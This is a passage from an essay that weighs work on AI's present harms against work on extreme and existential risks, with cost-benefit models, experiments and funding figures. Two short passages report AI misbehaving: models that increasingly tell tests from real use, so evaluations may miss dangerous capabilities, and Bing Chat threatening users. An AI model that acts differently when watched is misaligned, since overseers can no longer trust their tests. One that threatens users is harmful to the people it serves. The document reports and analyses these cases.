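The last of Ord's effects is serial depth. Builders have to finish one story of a skyscraper before they start the next, however many workers they have. Research that needs a long series of discoveries may have to start early for the same reason. Ord is least sure about this effect, because the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most.

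For research on how to control a machine that might be 30 years away, the five effects point to different starting dates for different tasks:

| Task | Better early or late | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out whether the danger is real | Early | Course setting |
| Training researchers in general methods | Early | Self-improvement |
| Recruiting people and raising money | Early | Growth |
| Research that must pass through many stages | Early, if the stages are long | Serial depth |
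| Designing a safeguard for one kind of machine | Late | Nearsightedness |

These tasks are harder to separate in practice. Ord accepts that some specialist research has to come early, because it can show whether a risk is credible, earn academic respect and give donors something concrete to support. One reader who replied to the Global Priorities Project's version of the essay went further, arguing that interesting research is better than talk about research at attracting people who want to do the work rather than discuss it. The reader also noted that a movement might disband before its members do the work they postponed.

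Another reader considered a case in which AI might arrive in either 10 or 50 years, with most safety research happening after year 20. Work done now would matter more in the 10-year case, because few other people would have contributed by then. A third reader objected that early researchers take the easiest problems and leave harder ones for everyone else, which cancels out their advantage. That objection is fair if the later researchers start before AI arrives, but in the 10-year case most of them would start too late.

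Ord's conclusions also depend on when he wrote. He relied on a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate was a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2040, or by 2050 among the most prominent researchers. That left 25 to 35 years, and he recommended more work on course setting, self-improvement and growth "over the next decade", with more direct research afterward. That decade ended in 2024. Even if 2040 is still the right date, only 14 years remain. Money invested at 3 percent in 2014 would have more than doubled by 2040, but money invested in 2026 would grow by only about 50 percent. By Ord's reasoning, the balance should now have shifted toward direct research, and it should shift further for anyone who expects AI sooner.

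His estimates of a tenth and a hundredfold are judgments rather than measurements, and he says quantitative models might lead to different conclusions. The estimates are more useful for deciding which kinds of work to do first than for calculating how much money each should get.

### A present harm and a distant disaster

A simple example shows how preparation time and uncertainty about when a disaster would happen affect what is lost by waiting. Problem A is a present harm that does 100 units of damage a year until someone fixes it. Problem B is a possible disaster with a 10 percent chance of doing 10,000 units of damage, so the expected loss is 1,000 units. An eight-year research program would halve the chance of disaster, so finishing it in time would reduce the expected loss by 500 units.

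If problem B can occur only in year 10, the program can start up to two years from now and still finish in time, so nothing is lost by waiting one year. Problem A is then more urgent, even though it would take five years to cause 500 units of harm.

Now suppose B's date has a 20 percent chance of being year 8 and an 80 percent chance of being year 10. A program that starts today would finish just in time for the earlier date, while one that starts next year would miss it. The expected loss from waiting a year is then 20 percent of 500, or 100, which is the same as for A.

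The table shows the total cost of longer waits.

| Years of waiting | Problem A | Problem B, certain to be year 10 | Problem B, 20% chance of year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 0 | 100 |
| 3 | 300 | 500 | 500 |
| 4 | 400 | 500 | 500 |

The loss from ignoring A grows steadily, while the loss from ignoring B jumps when a window closes. If the window were certain to close in year 10, a team that looked only one year ahead would postpone B twice without losing anything, then lose the whole 500 by postponing it a third time. The team needs to know when the window closes as well as how much it would lose by waiting another year.

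The tie between A and B depends heavily on the assumptions. The example assumes that an unfinished program gives no protection. If seven years of research gave seven-eighths of the protection, a one-year delay would lose 12.5 units instead of 100. If the chance of disaster were 1 percent instead of 10, the loss would be 10 units. If the chance of the early date were 40 percent instead of 20, it would be 200. People who agree about the loss from delaying A could easily disagree about B by a factor of ten or more.

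Even if each year of delay causes the same loss for both problems, the order matters to a team that can work on only one at a time. If A takes one year to fix and B takes eight, doing A first delays B by one year, for a loss of 100. Doing B first delays A by eight years, for a loss of 800. Quick repairs have an advantage because they delay other work for less time. This advantage shrinks if the present harm is hard to fix, or if the team keeps finding one more quick repair until it is too late to fix B.

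### The evidence dilemma

The example assumed a 20 percent chance of an early date, but governments often have to act before anyone can defend such an estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the evidence dilemma. Policymakers who act before they have strong evidence may adopt ineffective or even harmful measures, which may then become entrenched. Waiting for strong evidence may leave society exposed to serious harm.

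The dilemma is especially difficult for AI because the capabilities of the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law usually takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. The report gives an example of how early rules can become outdated. Some governments decide which models need stricter risk management by how much computing power developers used to train them. Developers have since found ways to improve a model by using more computing power when it answers questions, which a training threshold does not measure.

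One way to reduce the dilemma is to agree on a response in advance and carry it out only if particular evidence appears. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes frameworks that work this way, and others that require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. Waiting for evidence of danger lets a government avoid paying for safeguards it may never need, but that evidence has to arrive early enough. If Problem B can occur in year 10 and the remedy takes eight years, a warning in year 5 comes too late. Tests also have to detect the danger, and the 2026 edition reports that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed.

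*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) raises the more basic problem that waiting may not produce the evidence. AI companies hold much of the relevant information and often have no reason to publish it. In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes threatened users. Microsoft fixed the immediate problems but never published a report on the technical and institutional decisions behind them. The paper therefore recommends that governments begin with rules that help people identify and study risks, and lists 15 goals for such rules.

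The option value of waiting depends on what the decision-maker will learn in the meantime. For example, waiting has value for a landowner who will learn what the land is worth before the next period. If companies keep evidence about AI's problems to themselves, a government can wait a year and learn little. Requiring companies to report incidents would make any later wait more useful.

Casper and colleagues also argue that good results so far can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and that record was one reason engineers neglected safety warnings. They add that industries have put off regulation by demanding more evidence, as in the debates over tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. These cases show that a call for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but not that it usually is one. A claim about AI's future dangers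 may be wrong even if a company with money at stake disputes it.

The other side also has a reasonable argument. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a passage that Casper and his coauthors quote, object that nobody has past data to calibrate estimates of the risk from advanced AI. A group of 17 researchers led by Rishi Bommasani asks for a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy".

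A government can repeal a reporting requirement much more easily than it can undo a ban that has driven an industry abroad, so the requirement needs less evidence to justify it. Reporting still takes companies time and may expose trade secrets. The main disagreement is over measures such as mandatory limits on AI development, which are expensive if the danger is imaginary but may come too late if governments wait for proof.

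### Mistaking a deadline for importance

People can misjudge urgency even when they have all the evidence. In *The Mere Urgency Effect*, Zhu, Yang and Hsee (2018) studied whether a short deadline alone makes a task more attractive. They recognized that people often have good reasons to do an urgent task first. Important tasks may be harder and further from completion, urgent ones may offer a quicker and more certain reward, and people may plan to do the important task afterward. In their experiments, they tested for a preference that these reasons could not explain.

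*Mere Urgency Effect*, an issue of the marketing newsletter Why We Buy, describes one of the experiments. People chose between a task that earned five Hershey's Kisses and one that earned three. In the control group, 13.3 percent chose the smaller reward. More people chose it when they had only 10 minutes to do the three-chocolate task but 24 hours to do the five-chocolate one. Someone who could do both tasks would be right to start with the one that expires sooner, as with Guthmann's buttons, but someone who can do only one gets two fewer chocolates by choosing it.

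The effect was stronger among people who felt busy, according to Medical Xpress (2018), and weaker when the researchers pointed out the payoffs at the moment of choice. Meng Zhu told the Press Herald that people can be so occupied with time frames that they "lose sight of the outcomes". The stakes were only a few chocolates, so the experiments are weak evidence of how often a foundation with millions to spend makes the same mistake.

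Medical Xpress also describes a related paper, which found that people given more time for a task tend to think it is harder, and are then more likely to put it off or give up. If the same happens with research on advanced AI, people who expect such AI in 30 years may neglect even the work they would agree should start now.

A simple remedy, suggested by the finding about payoffs, is to write each task's expected result next to its deadline. Suppose the team auditing the court program is invited to comment on a minor purchasing rule by Friday. The comment would take a week and probably change nothing. Delaying the audit by that week would add 12 weeks of unjustified imprisonment.

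## The case for dealing with present harms first

In May 2023, hundreds of AI scientists, technology executives and other public figures signed the nonprofit Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) objected that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They wrote that other risks from AI are equally important and "much more urgent".

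They argued that signatories who believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone should demand that companies shut down their data centers now. If signatories instead thought the danger awaited some unpredictable scientific advance, they should give more weight to harms that people can reduce today. This argument overlooks the possibility that a distant danger needs work now, as Russell's asteroid example illustrates. It is also weaker for anyone who now expects AI that dangerous within a few years.

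Other reasons for putting present harms first depend much less on dates. People often group them under the word "urgent", but a good reply to one may not answer the others.

### People with a claim to help now

In the Scientific American article *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute and the linguist Emily Bender list harms AI already causes, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, and discrimination in housing, criminal justice and health care. Programs that manage workers underpay them, and contractors do repetitive, often traumatic work labeling data used to keep chatbots from producing the worst material. Any of these people could reasonably ask legislators and foundations why they put other problems first.

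Philosophers use the term moral urgency for the strength of a person's claim to help. It depends on how badly off the person will be without help and how much difference the help would make. In 1975, T. M. Scanlon gave the example of a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man may want the monument more than food, but he has a weaker claim to strangers' help in building it than in getting enough to eat.

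Moral urgency is different from how much is lost by waiting. A woman in prison because of a faulty score has a very strong claim to a lawyer's help, even if she would lose nothing by waiting a month because the court will not hear her case until June. Someone whose concert ticket becomes worthless at midnight would lose its whole value by waiting, but has almost no claim on a stranger's time.

The best reply to Hanna and Bender is that advanced AI also threatens people who are alive now. Suppose the team of five could spend its year either sparing one defendant two years of unjustified imprisonment or doing research that lowers, by one in a million, the chance of a disaster that would shorten the lives of everyone alive by an average of 40 years. The research gives each person an expected gain of about 21 minutes of life. The defendant's claim is far stronger than any other individual's,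 but added up over 8 billion people, the research saves an expected 320,000 years.

Some philosophers refuse to add up different people's claims at all. Others take a middle position, that the number of people matters only when their claims are similarly serious, so no number of 21-minute gains could outweigh two years in prison. But 21 minutes may not be the right description of what each person stands to lose. Everyone faces a tiny chance of dying early before the disaster, but loses decades if it happens. Someone who judges claims by the risk beforehand will help the defendant, while someone who judges them by the loss in the disaster may not.

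It matters less that present victims can be identified. Nobody knows which defendants the court program will score next year, but that does not weaken the case for auditing it.

### Documented harms and conjecture

The second argument is that people should act first on what they know. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis sorts the risks of AI into "observable" ones, such as job displacement, bias and the concentration of power, and "speculative" ones, such as a superintelligence with unintended goals. He writes that 60 years after I. J. Good described machines that improve themselves, no system has shown sustained, autonomous self-improvement. Human researchers produced every major new design between 2023 and 2025. He concludes that governments should turn to the observable risks.

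El Louadi's dividing line is less clear than it looks. He lists more than 300 million jobs "at risk" as the current impact of job displacement, but that figure is a forecast. Economists have measured much less displacement, and they dispute how much of it AI caused. Claims that nobody has observed something also need regular checking. His evidence stops in November 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes models that increasingly distinguish tests from real use. This falls well short of the "autonomous strategic awareness" he looked for and did not find, but it is some evidence in that direction.

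The philosopher Huw Price gives a more basic reply in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Criminal courts similarly require the prosecution to prove much more than the defense, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. Price thinks that people who want to set aside the risk of extinction carry the heavier burden of proof, since 8 billion people could die if they are wrong.

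Like Casper and colleagues, Price draws a lesson about false confidence from the Challenger disaster. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while its engineers estimated the risk at around 1 in 100. Price proposes holding AI that could threaten the whole species to a standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which he puts at roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights.

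One objection is that this principle would let anyone demand attention by describing a big enough disaster, however unlikely. Price accepts that this is a reasonable worry, but replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That won't satisfy El Louadi, who regards such estimates as conjecture. And even if a small probability is enough reason to take a risk seriously, it doesn't determine how much money the risk should get. Calo considered an AI apocalypse very unlikely, but accepted in 2017 that even a remote chance of one deserved some attention, so he and Price disagree mostly about how much attention it should get.

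More documentation of present harms may do little to settle whether they should come first. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests interviewed on the Lex Fridman podcast. They compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk and found that the two sides disagreed mostly about forecasts and causation, and rarely about current facts. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do today. They differ over how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure, so another study of biased software would probably not change Yampolskiy's mind. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, however, and what they say in an interview may not be what convinced them.

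### Work that results can correct

People can also find out whether work on present harms is succeeding. Crawford and Calo (2016) gave two examples. In the first, Chicago officials used an algorithm to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that the system made certain people more likely to be targets of police attention without reducing crime. In the second, a program that predicted complications from pneumonia worked well for most patients but advised doctors to send people with asthma home, despite their high risk. The program had learned from the hospital's records of people who needed further care. Those records rarely included people with asthma, because the hospital had always sent them straight to intensive care.

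In both cases, researchers could compare a system's output with what happened to people, find the fault and propose a change. Nobody can check a safeguard against superintelligence this way yet. Ord's point about nearsightedness also favors dealing with present harms first, since someone working on a problem decades away may not learn for years that she chose the wrong one.

Suppose five repairs look equally promising, but only one works. A team that can test one repair a month will find the right one within five months. A team that has to pick one and wait 30 years for the result has a one in five chance of success. If everything else is equal, the distant problem has to be more than five times as important to justify the team's effort. That is a large disadvantage, but the stakes people claim for advanced AI are far more than five times those of most present harms.

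A team also gets feedback from work on a present harm only if someone measures that harm. Otherwise, it has no more guidance than it would for a distant one. When Crawford and Calo wrote, there were no agreed methods for assessing the lasting effects of AI in hospitals and courtrooms, which was their main complaint.

The best reply is that a disaster of the kind Ord calls sudden and sharp would give people no chance to learn from failure. Early research is less efficient without feedback, but it is just as necessary. Lazar and colleagues respond by asking why anyone would trust people to handle the risks of future AI if they won't do the hard work of handling today's. That is a good reason to build competence on present problems, but it does not show that the competence will transfer to future ones.

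### Someone to hold responsible

The fourth argument is that identifiable people caused the harm. A company sold the court the scoring program, and officials chose to buy it. Defendants can sue, regulators can impose fines, and the court can cancel the contract. Many people also think that stopping a wrong takes priority over preventing a misfortune, just as a landlord who broke a boiler has to repair it before he gives to charity.

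In a 2023 essay for Undark, Calo argued that AI companies would prefer to talk about the hypothetical threat of extinction because it costs them much less than dealing with the harms they already cause. Fixing errors and bias requires staff and money, an expense shareholders dislike, and he noted that the market had recently rewarded companies for laying off staff from their privacy, security and ethics teams. He expected action on extinction to consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories.

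One reply draws on a passage by the philosopher Heather Douglas, which Price quotes. Douglas observes that the law already holds people responsible for imposing risks. The police can charge a reckless driver who has not hit anyone. Likewise, if building a certain kind of AI exposes everyone to a serious risk of death, its developers are responsible for that risk now, even if no one has yet been harmed.

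Recklessness is hard to prove. A court can compare a driver's speed with the limit, but AI has no equivalent limit, and Price acknowledges that the institutions that could judge such risks don't exist yet. For now, it is much easier to hold someone responsible for present harm.

This is a better guide to who should pay than to where an outsider should help. If a lawsuit would make the vendor repair its program anyway, the team of five could do more good elsewhere. But if no lawyer can sue without an audit, the team could produce one and so make the vendor pay for a repair the team could never afford.

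### The distraction argument

All four arguments could be sound even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. According to the distraction argument, talking about extinction is itself harmful because it draws attention and money away from present harms. Crawford and Calo made this complaint about researchers in 2016. A year later, Calo extended it to policymakers and called opportunity cost the strongest argument against focusing on killer machines. He conceded in Undark that society can deal with both in theory, but argued that in practice "money and attention are finite".

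The best-known version of this case is Nature's June 2023 editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argues that talk of doomsday does damage in two ways. The image of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete to build it, which brings in investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. Talk of doomsday also lets company executives and technologists dominate the discussion, leaving out other communities.

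Critics have continued to make this argument as the technology has changed. In May 2026, Bender told the BBC that companies' warnings about their own products were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). She said the warnings drew attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* cites the philosopher David Thorstad's claim that political leaders use talk of existential risk to hide their own failure to deal with AI's present problems.

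Price wrote his paper largely as a reply to the Nature editorial. He argues that the editors could not have had the expertise to dismiss a danger that some of the field's leading scientists take seriously, and that doing so was "little short of reckless". He also objects to their attack on the motives of the people giving the warning. He says that safety teams often face such attacks, and that under a good procedure they are ignored unless they bear on whether the advice is credible.

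An executive's motives matter when their word is the main evidence for a warning, so it is reasonable to give less weight to a warning that also advertises the company. The same reasoning does not apply to every academic who gives the warning, and a claim that helps a company can still be true.

Price agrees that money and time are limited. He thinks the best response is for one community to work on both kinds of risk, because regulators will have to deal with both and today's decisions will limit later ones. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't settle whether concern about extinction crowds out concern about present harms, a factual question that researchers can test.

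### An experiment with headlines

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether narratives about existential risk distract the public from AI's immediate harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments, which ran between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 participants. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Nobody took part in more than one. The researchers preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they could not choose them to fit the results.

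One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short lead text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate risks, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

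The table shows how the existential headlines changed average ratings, with adjusted P values in brackets. A P value is the probability of seeing an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines did nothing, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted theirs because they tested 69 hypotheses, and about three of those tests would be expected to pass that threshold by luck even if the headlines had no effect.

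| Rating | Scale | First test | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (below 0.01), Study 1 | +0.25 (0.01) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01), Study 1 | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (0.37), Study 2 | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (0.051), Study 2 | +0.11 (0.67) |

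The headlines made people more worried about existential risk, although the effect was less certain when Study 3 measured it on a ten-point scale (+0.31, adjusted P = 0.25). In Study 1, people who read about extinction also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harm, whereas a distraction effect would have made them think it less capable. Study 3 found a smaller rise that could easily be due to chance.

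The drop of 0.42 in Study 2 is the best evidence for the distraction argument. People who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would have a slightly smaller impact, though the difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Study 3, with more participants, found a small rise instead, which could also be chance. The drop was most likely a fluke, but Study 3 was not an exact repeat. It had no British participants and asked people to rate every statement in a category instead of one chosen at random.

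Hoes and Gilardi also found that people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read. Their conclusion that there is no consistent evidence of distraction is well supported. The paper's title is stronger than that, because failing to find a consistent effect does not prove there is none.

The experiments also leave out the scarcity Calo complained about. A participant can rate both kinds of harm nine out of ten, but a legislative committee with four days of hearings cannot spend all four on each. Reading five headlines is also very different from following years of news coverage, and the participants were members of the public, who do not assign research grants or draft laws. After a briefing on extinction, a senator might remain just as worried about biased software and still give the only open hearing slot to extinction. To find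 out whether that happens, researchers have to look at budgets, legislation, and what experts choose to work on.

### Budgets and institutions

El Louadi lists the misallocation of resources as a "direct, observable" consequence of confusing speculative risks with real ones, but he gives no figure for the money diverted. Grants from two large American foundations are evidence against such a diversion, at least for 2023. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, raising the annual amount from about $114,000 to about $443,000. The MacArthur Foundation's two-year grant to AI for the People, which also works on present harms, rose from $200,000 in 2021 to $350,000 in 2023. That November, ten foundations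 promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present effects.

These figures make it very unlikely that funding for work on present harms suddenly collapsed. They are weaker evidence about slower changes, because foundations often plan grants months ahead and may have approved some of these grants before the statement. They also can't show what the groups would have received if nobody had been talking about extinction.

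Shares of funding can mislead on their own, because a share can fall while the amount grows. Suppose funders spend $80 million on present harms and $20 million on extreme risks, and a few years later spend $90 million and $60 million. The share for present harms has fallen from 80 to 60 percent, but the amount has risen by $10 million. This is crowding out only if present harms would otherwise have received more than $90 million. If the extra money for extreme risks came from donors who would have spent it on pandemics, work on present harms did not lose any funding.

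Governments provide evidence on both sides. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued five months after the statement, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. But at the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to extinction, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organizers said that national governments and existing international processes were better placed to handle present harms. This division of labor is reasonable if they do handle them, but it still left critics of present systems with a smaller share of the agenda at the year's most prominent AI meeting.

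In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Bias clearly became a lower priority, but not obviously because of fear of extinction, since the new remit included fraud and child sexual abuse, which are present harms, alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The change is better evidence that the government put security ahead of fairness than that it put future harms ahead of present ones.

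Both kinds of work can also suffer for reasons unrelated to any competition between them. When President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he removed its provisions on both discrimination and dangerous models. Similarly, Calo said ethics staff were laid off because shareholders wanted lower costs, and shareholders would have wanted that whether or not anyone was worried about extinction.

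Attention to present harms can also crowd out existential risk. The Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, while existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers recommend that campaigners talk about everyday concerns, in the hope that public pressure will lead to broader controls on AI. A campaign that follows this advice may get a law on children's chatbots but nothing that reduces the risk of extinction. As with the headline experiments, though, the test measured how people responded to messages, not where money or legislative time went.

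The team of five faces a trade-off regardless of this evidence. Total funding for work on AI's problems may grow enough to support both kinds, but if the five spend the year auditing the court program, they can't spend it studying how to control a more capable machine.

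## The case for putting extreme outcomes first

The simplest argument for spending the year on control depends only on the lives of people alive now. There are about 8 billion of them, so anything that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in 100,000 saves 80,000 lives in expectation. Very few projects on present harms could claim to save that many.

It is much harder to show that a project lowers the chance by that much. Suppose AI has a 1 percent chance of causing extinction, and 1,000 researchers working for ten years could remove a tenth of that risk. Together they would lower the chance of extinction by one in 1,000. If each researcher's year of work contributed equally, the team of five would lower it by one in 2 million, saving 4,000 lives in expectation. If the chance of extinction were 0.1 percent and the researchers could remove only a hundredth of it, the team would save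 40 lives in expectation.

At 40 years lost per death, saving 40 lives would preserve 1,600 years of life, still far more than the 60 years of imprisonment the court audit would prevent. But the second set of guesses cut the estimate by a factor of 100, and if the new estimate is too high by the same factor, the correct figure is only 16 years.

### An ordinary cost-benefit test

Governments already put a dollar value on small reductions in the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one in 10,000 chance of dying this year, together they would pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life, and $7 million is about the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses.

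In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this method to disasters that kill at least 5 billion people. They rely mainly on Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17 percent. If the risk is the same in every decade, an American has about a 1 percent chance of dying in such a disaster within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

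They then consider a ten-year American program costing less than $400 billion. Most of the money would go to biological defenses, such as vaccines, protective equipment and a network that checks wastewater for new pathogens. AI safety and governance would get up to $10 billion. Shulman and Thornley assume that the program would lower the chance of a global catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points, and work out what that is worth:

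1. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of Americans, so the program would save about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
2. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
3. Discounting at 7 percent a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion.
4. About 80 percent of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, which leaves $517 billion.

The program would therefore be worth its cost even if the government cared only about Americans alive today. Several of these assumptions are deliberately cautious. The benefits are over 20 times the cost with the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life, a 3 percent discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 points, which Shulman and Thornley think more realistic.

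The weak point is the estimate of how much the program would reduce risk, which is a judgment. They defend it by imagining a large set of worlds like ours and claiming that the program would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar, but their cautious figures leave little room for error. For Americans alive today, the program breaks even at a reduction of about 0.08 percentage points, so it would fail to break even if the true reduction were half of the 0.1 points they assume.

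We can also learn little about AI in particular from their total, because AI accounts for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in costs that they list. On the same cautious figures, counting all the Americans saved, spending $10 billion on AI safety would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. Nobody has measured how much $10 billion of safety research would change the risk, though a reduction that small sounds easy to achieve.

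### How much of national income to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from advanced AI is at least that large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person.

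How much to spend also depends on what the money can achieve. In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between consumption and safety, and a single risk of extinction arrives at the end of the period. If x is spending on safety, the chance of extinction is:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the chance with no spending, φ is the share of it that spending could ever remove, and α is how quickly spending removes that share. Each additional dollar removes less risk than the one before. Jones gives each assumption a baseline value and, for simulations, a range in which every value is equally likely.

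| Assumption | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money could ever remove | 50% | 0 to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the risk arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

With the baseline values, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the chance of extinction from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations, the best amount averages 8.1 percent of GDP. It is at least 1 percent in about two-thirds of the simulations and nearly always zero in the rest.

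Those zeros matter as much as the average. The value of the first dollar spent on safety is the value of the removable risk times the effectiveness of spending times the number of years. A life is worth about 120 years of consumption, after allowing for discounting and the ten years that pass first, so removing half of a 1 percent risk to it is worth 0.6 of a year's income. Multiplying that by 0.5 for effectiveness and by 10 years makes the first dollar worth about $3. If the risk is only 0.1 percent, the first dollar is worth 30 cents, so the right amount to spend is zero.

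Jones has some evidence that his baseline risk is not too high. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. He has much less evidence for how effective spending on AI safety would be, since no country has ever spent a year's GDP on it. Gilson (2026) quotes him as admitting that he can't say exactly what the right number is.

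One percent of American GDP is about $280 billion a year, at least seven times the annual cost of Shulman and Thornley's program. They priced a list of specific projects, whereas Jones assumed that useful projects exist for whatever sum people choose to spend. His result is a good reason to look for such projects, but it doesn't show that any particular one will work.

### Adding future generations

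Neither calculation gives extra weight to the people who would never be born if humanity died out. When Jones adds one future generation as large as the present one, his baseline rises from 15.8 to 29.5 percent of GDP, and other writers include far more future people.

In a 2013 paper on existential risk as a global priority, Bostrom estimated that an existential catastrophe would mean the loss of more than 10^16 (10 million billion) human lives. A population of 1 billion people who each live 100 years would produce that many lives in a billion years. He called the estimate conservative because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes Bostrom's conclusion that lowering the risk by "one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least 100 million lives. A millionth of a percentage point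 is one in 100 million, and 10^16 lives divided by 100 million is 100 million lives.

Under Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, people trying to do good impartially should maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes the idea that people who care about the long-term future should work only on avoiding such catastrophes.

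The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defend a more general view called strong longtermism. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), they argue that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. In an earlier version, quoted in Matthews's *The case for caring about the year 3000*, they wrote that people can often start by ignoring an action's effects in the first 100 or even 1,000 years, and that short-run effects "act as little more than tie-breakers".

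Someone following Greaves and MacAskill would ignore near-term effects only at first, then use them to choose between projects that are almost equally good for the far future. Suppose three projects would do 1,000,000, 999,900 and 5 units of good in the far future, and 10, 400 and 900 units in the next century. This person would use the far-future figures to rule out the third project, then the near-term figures to choose the second over the first.

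The third project could be the audit of the court program, if 5 is the right far-future figure for it. That figure could be much higher if the audit established a legal right that lasted for centuries. Strong longtermism ranks projects by their lasting effects, so it does not automatically favor work on AI's long-term problems over work on its near-term ones.

The argument combines four premises:

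- *Future people count.* This makes extinction worse than 8 billion deaths. People who discount the future heavily, or who see no loss when someone is never born, will reject it.
- *The future could be very long and good.* This supplies the enormous number of lives. If most future lives were miserable, extending the future would not be a benefit.
- *People today can change the chance of reaching it.* Extinction is permanent, so preventing it this century affects every later one. Without this premise, the size of the future would have no bearing on what anyone should do.
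- *Expected value is the right way to compare options.* This allows a tiny chance of saving 10^16 lives to outweigh the certainty of saving a million.

Shulman and Thornley don't try to refute any of these, but they argue that the conclusion goes too far for a democratic government. If the loss of future generations is overwhelmingly bad, a government should make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk. It might cut pensions and medical care to fund underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilization. Voters would reject this, and Shulman and Thornley argue that a policy based on ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. This gives campaigners a convincing reason to use the argument about living people. It doesn't help a private donor, who doesn't need voters' support, decide whether the longtermist argument is true.

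### Why a high risk can make prevention worth less

People who want to put extinction first often say the risk is very high. Ord, for example, puts the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that such estimates can weaken the longtermist case, and he develops the point in *High risk, low reward*. He starts from a simple model from Ord.

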